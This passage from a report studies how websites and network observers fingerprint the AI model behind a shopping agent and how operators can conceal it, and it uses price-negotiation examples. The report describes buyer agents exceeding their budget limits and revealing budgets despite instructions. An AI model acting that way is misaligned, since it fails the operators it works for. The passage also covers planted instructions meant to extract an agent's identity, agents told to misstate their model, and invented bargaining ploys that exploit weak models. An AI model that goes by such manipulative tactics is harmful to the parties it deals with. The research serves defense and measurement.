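The procedure roughly halved the unprepared classifier's score, though 0.443 is still well above the 0.25 expected by chance with four models. After retraining, the classifier scored slightly higher than it had without the procedure, possibly because the procedure removed much of the variation between visits by the same model, which made the remaining differences between models clearer. The last row shows that the counterparty doesn't need to know whether a visitor is using the procedure.

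A private procedure that changes often would force the counterparty to keep collecting new data, but it would also affect what the agent buys. An agent that opens results in the order shown gives more influence to whoever sets that order, and on a marketplace that is often the party the operator is hiding from. The experiment measured how well the classifier recognized the models but didn't test whether the models still found the right product.

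The procedure also works only to the extent that the model follows it. The harness could enforce it by typing the search, opening the first five results and clicking the exact center of every button. The model would then only read the pages and choose. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test this stricter version. It should hide much more, since the harness would determine nearly all the clicks and pauses. But it would probably fail on pages its programmers hadn't foreseen, such as one that requires a frame size before showing any bicycles.

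### Private harnesses

A harness that nobody else has can give an operator a stronger disguise, at least at first. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six models in both Midscene.js and Browser Use, which gives the model the page's underlying text as well as screenshots. Classifiers trained and tested on the same harness scored between 0.80 and 0.83. Training on one harness and testing on the other lowered the scores to between 0.10 and 0.21, about chance level (0.17). The harness determines which actions are available and how the software carries them out, so the same model leaves a different trail in each.

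Training on visits from both harnesses brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A website can therefore train its classifier on any popular harness it can install, but it can't install a private one. A private harness protects the operator better than delays or a fixed procedure, because the website can't easily produce the labeled examples it would need for retraining. This evidence is thin because it covers only two harnesses, and a classifier trained on 20 might find patterns that carry over to a harness it hasn't seen.

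The protection also depends on whether customers can choose which model drives the agent. If they can, a website's owner can become a customer, send the agent to the site with each model in turn, and label the visits by model. Otherwise, the owner can learn to recognize the agent but not the model it runs.

Recognizing the agent may be enough, however. Wang and colleagues compared seven browsing agents, including OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, on a website they built for the purpose. Some agents pasted text into a field, while others typed it letter by letter. Some deleted and retyped what they had written, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. These habits distinguished the agents from one another and from 56 students. Many of the differences probably come from each product's own harness, not the model. *Whose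 Agent Are You?* (2026) adds signals from outside the page, such as the timing of an agent's web traffic and details of how its software sets up connections.

A private harness hides the model but makes the operator's agents easy to pick out, because nobody else's agents behave quite like them. If a news story or a careless employee then reveals the model, any site that recognizes the harness can identify the model too. Agents that use a popular harness look more like other operators' agents, but websites can train classifiers for that harness in advance.

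### Identification through tools

Many agents work through tools instead of web pages. A shop might let agents place orders by sending structured requests to its server, with fields for the item, price and delivery date. The shop then sees what the model puts in the fields and how the model reacts when the server rejects a request, but it sees no clicks or scrolling.

In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified models by how agents reacted to errors. They told agents to copy awkward strings, such as an identifier containing an invisible character, into a tool. Models divide such strings into tokens differently, and some then produce a malformed request, which the software rejects with an error message. After one such error, the smaller version of Llama 3 often cut the string short and failed again, while the larger one more often corrected the formatting.

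The first error alone identified the right model among six in 67% of tests, but couldn't distinguish two sizes of the same model. Adding the sequence of repairs raised accuracy to 96% with 50 strings and 93% with ten. Telling the models to deny their identity, or to follow a strict output format, left accuracy above 94%. The models are old (the best known is GPT-4o), and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

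The operator can change the harness to hide much of this. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software that puts every request into a standard format and strips out invisible characters may hide part of the signal. This would rarely interfere with the agent's task, since an order for a bicycle, for example, seldom contains invisible characters. The harness could also stop the agent after its first error, which would hide how it corrects mistakes, but the agent would then abandon a purchase because of a mistyped postcode.

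In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the observer sees only what arrives at its own server. They built decoy servers that appear to hold passwords and keys, and let hacking agents running on 15 models attack them. To get the passwords, an agent had to fill in forms that looked routine, such as a record of a planned change. They wanted to help defenders learn what is attacking them, but a shop could design its order forms the same way.

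One required field was for the model's name. In a comparison of five models, the agents entered their true name in 14 of 15 runs. When the researchers instead planted an instruction in the server's text telling the agent to report its model, every agent recognized the trick, and none gave its true name in 30 runs. Screening incoming text for planted instructions may therefore miss an ordinary required field, so it would be safer for the harness to fill in such fields with a fixed value.

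An agent that gives a false model name on a form can still be identified from the rest of what it writes there. The researchers told agents running on six models to claim to be a different model, and they did so in 92% of runs. A classifier that looked only at short letter sequences in their writing still identified the right model 77% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction.

That classifier was trained on writing from the same models, harnesses and tasks. In the main tests, which covered all 15 models, a classifier using only writing identified the right model in 45% of runs on one decoy service and 54% on another, where chance is about 7%. With a harness absent from the training data, the figures were 41% and 51%. Identification by writing therefore carries over between harnesses far better than identification by clicks, so a private harness won't hide a model that writes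 long explanations to a shop. The operator would need to reword the explanations or, better, replace free text with only the item, price and date.

An agent's requests can also help identify its harness. *Say Shibboleth* used another decoy that left a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness gave up, and checked whether the harness sent several requests at once. The decoy also displayed passwords in different forms, because some harnesses hide parts of a password before the model sees it. Together, these clues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

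Editing an agent's final message doesn't change the evidence in its actions. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* identified 24 models from how they carried out small programming jobs, such as whether they ran the tests after an edit and how they responded when a test contradicted the written requirements. With separate reference data for each of three harnesses, accuracy was between 91% and 99%. In a smaller test with six models, the researchers removed model names from the final answer, tidied its spacing and added a notice withholding the model's identity. Accuracy stayed at 100% in one harness and 97% in another, because the commands and edits hadn't changed. The researchers didn't test agents that switch models partway through a job, so it's still unclear how well mixed routing would hide a model from this method.

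### Encrypted traffic

Someone who can't read an agent's messages may still recognize its model. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded encrypted traffic while ten small open models sent their answers piece by piece. An observer on the route, such as an internet provider, sees only the size, direction and timing of each packet of data. A classifier identified the right model from these features 93.2% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

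The researchers then tried two defenses that change what the model writes. Adding instructions before and after the user's prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.5%. Changing the temperature lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%, depending on the setting. These figures probably overstate the protection, because the classifier was trained on traffic with the original settings and Pouryousef and colleagues don't report retraining it.

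Most of the evidence was in the bursts, which are runs of packets traveling in the same direction. In a related test, burst measurements alone identified the model 94.2% of the time, nearly as often as all the measurements together (95.7%). Changing the wording affects the bursts only indirectly. To hide them, the service would have to pad its packets, send dummy packets or release text in larger batches, all of which use more data or add delay.

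The bicycle seller usually can't observe this traffic, because it passes between the operator's software and the company that runs the model. The operator's internet provider can observe it, and so can anyone who controls the operator's office network.

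## What concealment is worth in a negotiation

Concealing a model helps the operator only if the counterparty would act differently after identifying it. In a price negotiation, that change in behavior has a dollar value.

In a hypothetical sale, an item is worth $100 to the buyer's operator, whose agent runs on one of two models. Model A accepts any price up to $90, and model B any price up to $60. The seller has no costs and considers the two models equally likely. It names a single price, which the agent accepts or refuses.

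If the seller knows which model the operator runs, it asks for $90 when the model is A and $60 when it is B. The operator gains $10 with A and $40 with B, an average of $25.

If the seller can't tell the models apart, it must ask the same price for both. Asking $90 succeeds half the time and earns $45 on average, while asking $60 always succeeds. The seller therefore asks $60, and the operator gains $40 with either model. Concealment is worth $15 per sale on average, but only operators that use A benefit, because those that use B gain $40 with or without it.

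### How accurate the seller has to be

Suppose the seller guesses correctly with probability *q*, whichever model it faces. Because the two models are equally common, a guess of A is also right with probability *q*. After guessing A, asking $90 earns the seller an average of $90*q*, while asking $60 earns $60 for certain. The higher price earns more on average only if *q* is above two thirds. After guessing B, the seller always asks $60.

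When *q* is above two thirds, there are four possible outcomes:

| Real model | Seller's guess | Probability | Price asked | Operator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | *q*/2 | $90 | $10 |
| A | B | (1 − *q*)/2 | $60 | $40 |
| B | A | (1 − *q*)/2 | $90 | $0 (no deal) |
| B | B | *q*/2 | $60 | $40 |

Multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the results gives 5*q* + 20(1 − *q*) + 0 + 20*q*, or 20 + 5*q*. The next table shows the result for several accuracies.

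| Seller's accuracy | Deals lost | Operator's average gain | Seller's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $25.00 | $75.00 |
| 95% | 2.5% | $24.75 | $72.75 |
| 80% | 10% | $24.00 | $66.00 |
| 70% | 15% | $23.50 | $61.50 |
| Two thirds or less | 0% | $40.00 | $60.00 |

A defense that lowers the seller's accuracy from 95% to 80% leaves the operator slightly worse off and prevents more deals. The seller mistakes A for B as often as B for A, but the first mistake saves the operator $30 and the second costs it $40. The operator benefits only when the seller becomes so unsure that it stops asking for $90.

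The threshold is the lower limit divided by the higher one. If B's limit were $80, the seller would have to be right 89% of the time for asking $90 to be worth the risk, but concealment would be worth only $5. If B's limit were $45, the seller would only have to be right more than 50% of the time.

The threshold also depends on how common each model is. If only one buyer in five uses A, the seller again needs 89% accuracy. If four in five use it, a seller who can't identify models will ask everyone for $90, since that earns $72 on average. Operators then gain $8 on average, compared with $16 if the seller could identify every model. The loss falls on the few operators with firm agents, which refuse to pay $90 and so miss the deal.

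Keeping the seller's average accuracy below two thirds doesn't guarantee protection, because the seller sets its price case by case. Suppose it is certain of the model in 30% of negotiations and can only guess in the rest. It is right 65% of the time overall, but it asks $90 whenever it is certain the model is A, which lowers the operator's average gain from $40 to $35.50. The accuracies measured for each defense are also hard to compare with this threshold, because most come from tests with many candidate models, some of which may accept the same price.

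This result also depends on the seller naming only one price. If the seller could ask $90 first and drop to $60 after a refusal, it would earn the full $75 without identifying the model. Concealment therefore protects a haggling agent only if the agent rejects high opening prices or if a refusal is risky for the seller, for example because the buyer may go elsewhere.

### Concealment and unpredictability

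An operator can get the same protection without keeping its models secret. Suppose its software picks a model at random after the seller names a price, and the seller knows both models and how often the software uses each. If the software picks A a fraction *s* of the time, a seller who asks $90 earns 90*s* dollars on average. As long as *s* is at most two thirds, the seller asks $60 instead, and the operator gains $40 every time.

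The protection disappears just above that share. If A handles 70% of requests, asking $90 earns $63, and the operator's average gain falls to $7. An even split is safer because the protection still holds if a seller somewhat overestimates A's share from a small sample of answers.

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between knowing an agent's probabilities and knowing its next move. Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors for him, and Alice can study the robot first. If the robot chooses each move with probability one third, using random numbers she can't predict, studying it doesn't help her. But if Bob picks at random among three robots, each of which always plays the same move, Alice can learn the move by studying the one he sent.

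Bob chooses at random both times, but in the second case he chooses before Alice looks. An operator that draws one model at the start of each conversation has the same problem. Drawing a new model for every message avoids this, but then a seller who asks for $90 twice has a 75% chance of reaching model A at least once. To prevent this, the software should record refused prices and keep refusing them.

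The software should also make the random choice itself, since most of the models in Foster's matching-pennies experiment were partly predictable.

### A firm limit

A simpler way for the operator to gain $40 is to have its software reject every price above $60, whichever model writes the messages. The seller then can't get more than $60, even if it identifies the model or rents both models to practice on.

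Models sometimes break limits given to them as instructions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products and told the buyer's agent never to exceed a stated budget. GPT-4o mini broke this rule in 0.4% of cases, o4-mini in 3.0% and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 11.8%. All these models are old, but ordinary software can check a price against a budget without ever making this mistake.

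The operator should also tell the model only the lower limit, because an agent can't reveal the $100 figure if it has never received it. Many of the buyers' agents revealed their budgets when sellers asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Sellers then raised their prices toward the budget, and some buyers paid more than the listed retail price. Agents with lower budgets also negotiated larger discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by almost 9 percentage points. Part of that gap may be automatic, since an agent with little money can't stay within its budget without a large discount.

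However, a firm limit rules out some good deals. A seller whose own cost is $70 can't accept $60, although both sides would gain at $80. Suppose some sellers have this cost and the rest have none. An operator known to use model A gains $10 from each seller, because they all ask $90. With the $60 limit, it gains $40 from each seller without costs and nothing from the others. The limit is better unless more than three quarters of sellers have the $70 cost.

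### When an agent gains from being recognized

The operator could set a much lower limit, such as $20. If a seller with no costs knows about this limit, it will ask $20, since asking more earns nothing, and the operator will gain $80. If the seller doesn't recognize the agent, it will ask $60 and the agent will refuse, so concealment would cost the operator the whole $80. Any agent can claim to have a limit, so the seller needs a reason to believe it, such as a record of the agent's past deals. A seller that expects to meet the agent often may still refuse to sell for $20, in the hope that the operator will raise the limit.

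Operators that use model B in the original example also have a reason to reveal their model. When the seller is right 80% of the time, they gain only $32 on average, because the seller mistakes B for A the rest of the time. Proving which model they use would bring their average gain back to $40. But if they all did so, the seller would conclude that every agent without proof runs on A and ask it for $90. Operators that use A can therefore hide only while enough operators that use B also offer no proof.

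Some kinds of cooperation depend on each side being able to inspect the other. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers two programmers who each decide whether to share disk space. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 4. In this prisoner's dilemma, refusing to share is better for each programmer whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

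Tennenholtz lets each programmer submit a program that can read the other's text before deciding. Suppose both submit a program that shares if the other program is identical to it and otherwise refuses. The programs match, so both share, and each programmer gets 3. A programmer who submits anything else faces a refusal and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least as much as it would if the others did their best to punish it.

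The rule is fragile because one extra space in either program would end the cooperation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The small chance of cooperating unconditionally keeps the two programs from simulating each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) studies programs that simulate their opponents in this way, and so treat opponents that act alike the same.

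For such a check, the other side would need to inspect or run the whole shopping agent, which could reveal the buyer's limit. Knowing the name of the agent's model isn't enough, because the operator's instructions also affect what the agent does.

Unpredictability protects an agent in a price negotiation, but it can make cooperation harder. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps the $100,000. Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to learn how likely the robot is to cooperate, but not what it will do this time. Bob then has a reason to lower that probability to 100/120, or 83.3%, where Alice's expected gain from lending is zero. She can't earn back the $2,000, so she neither inspects the robot nor makes the loan.

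Giving Alice a safer alternative can restore cooperation. Suppose she can also make a smaller investment that earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. Bob must now keep the probability of cooperation at 75/85, or 88.2%, because below that she would switch to the safer investment. At that probability, the full loan earns her about $5,900 on average, which is more than the inspection costs.

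Complete predictability can also prevent cooperation. Bob won't deal with Alice if she could predict the password he needs to protect his profits. An operator may likewise want to let others check how its agent generally behaves while keeping particular facts secret, such as the buyer's limit.

### How much models differ as bargainers

The illustration assumes that one model pays 50% more than the other. Zhu and colleagues measured real differences by having each of the nine models play both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. They used 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate, and ran each negotiation with five budgets. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and negotiations could last up to 30 rounds.

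The choice of model mattered much more for sellers than for buyers. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers' average discounts were 2.6 percentage points apart. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model changed the average discount by up to 14.9 points.

The researchers compared pairings of models on 39 cases where every pairing reached a deal, using DeepSeek-R1 against itself as the baseline. Replacing the buyer with GPT-3.5 raised the average payment by about 2%, while replacing the seller with GPT-3.5 cut the seller's income by about 14%. These percentages mostly reflect expensive items, since the average payment was about $1.4 million. At 2%, the buyer's agent would have only $1.60 to protect on an $80 bicycle.

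Anthropic found a larger difference between buyers in *Project Deal*, which used much cheaper goods. In two of the four parallel versions of its employee marketplace, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers for the same item, and Opus sellers received $2.68 more than Haiku sellers. Both differences were more than 10% of the average price, which was $20.05. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller. Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, so an operator can't rely on its customers to notice a weak bargainer.

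Telling the agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' initial asking prices. This is another reason to put a limit in the software instead of asking the model to be tough.

Some models are also easier to rehearse against than others. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 mini followed much the same strategy in most scenarios, while o4-mini was extremely sensitive to context. A seller that doesn't know the buyer's instructions would probably learn more from rehearsing against a model like GPT-4.1 mini.

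These experiments show differences between models that a seller could exploit, but none measured how much more a seller earns by identifying the buyer's model before naming a price.

### Whether knowing the partner helps

Choi and colleagues tested whether language models benefit from knowing which model they are working with. In the first test, four models wrote explanations of 100 mathematics problems to help six other models solve them. Each explainer did this once with the solver's name and once without it. When the explainer had the name, weaker solvers such as Mistral 7B improved by up to 10%, while strong ones hardly improved.

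In the second test, a model answered each question twice, once knowing which model would judge the answer and once without knowing. Most judges preferred the answers written for them. But when DeepSeek judged its own answers, the informed ones won only 0.63 times as often as the uninformed ones. In the third test, models tried to persuade other models to produce harmful content, and Choi and colleagues found no significant overall benefit from knowing the target's name.

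None of these tests involved haggling. They measure what a model can do with a name and what it learned in training, and a seller can learn more than that by rehearsing against a copy.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied haggling in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, but they revealed the other side's preferences rather than which model it was. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated a car purchase with ten terms, such as price, color and warranty. They ran 100 negotiations with no extra information and 100 in which the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities.

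The list helped the buyer, whose average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719 on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal. The seller's average fell from 0.446 to 0.402, a drop small enough to be chance, but the list clearly gave the seller no advantage. The seller often identified the buyer's priorities correctly in its reasoning, but then conceded on them without getting enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

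A bicycle seller would therefore gain little by telling its own agent, "The buyer runs on Claude." It would do better to try many opening prices against a rented copy of Claude and have its agent open with the one that earns most. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), from Microsoft Research, gives some support for this. It examined two skills in understanding others, and only skill at forecasting the other side's next action predicted how well a negotiation went. A seller can make such forecasts directly by running a copy of the other side's model.

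### Bargaining well without knowing the model

Concealing a model doesn't protect it from bargaining skills that work against any model. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer by rewarding it for low prices within its budget. The buyer was trained only against a seller running on the same base model, but it also did well against stronger sellers that weren't used in training.

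Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers based on Google's Gemma 4 against buyers running on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers it had not trained against, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. A deal scored between 0 and 1 for the seller, and a failure to agree scored −0.3. Training raised the 12-billion-parameter seller's average from 0.525 to 0.601. The two frontier models scored 0.515 and 0.504 as sellers.

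One of the smallest sellers, trained with an unusually high learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), improved mainly against GPT-5.6 Terra, which is from the same family as the buyers it trained against. Its average was 0.175 higher against Terra than against Claude, while the difference for other sellers of its size was at most 0.079. Training can therefore produce skills that work mostly on one kind of opponent, but there was only one buyer from each family, so the cause could be something specific to Terra.

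A counterparty can also try the same tricks on every agent it meets. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) generated about 30,000 bargaining tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles without tailoring them to any one model. In one tactic, inspired by an article on neural networks, the buyer claimed that a mathematical fault kept its wallet from paying more than $3 per coffee bean. In another, the buyer cited a made-up "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at $2.

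The researchers gave these tactics to a GPT-5 buyer in a simple coffee market. The seller had ten beans worth $4 each to it, and the buyer valued them at $8 each. A GPT-5 seller never accepted less than $4 in 1,000 negotiations where the buyer didn't use the tactics. When the buyer used them, the GPT-5 seller sold at a loss 0.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.2%, and the small Qwen3-4B 17.1%. These figures leave out bad deals that still covered the seller's cost, such as selling at $4.50 instead of $6.

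Against an agent like the one running on Qwen3-4B, a counterparty could try a few tactics without first identifying the model. Against a stronger model, a random tactic would almost always fail, so identifying the model would be more useful. If a few of the 30,000 tactics work reliably on that model, the counterparty could find them by testing them all on a copy of it.
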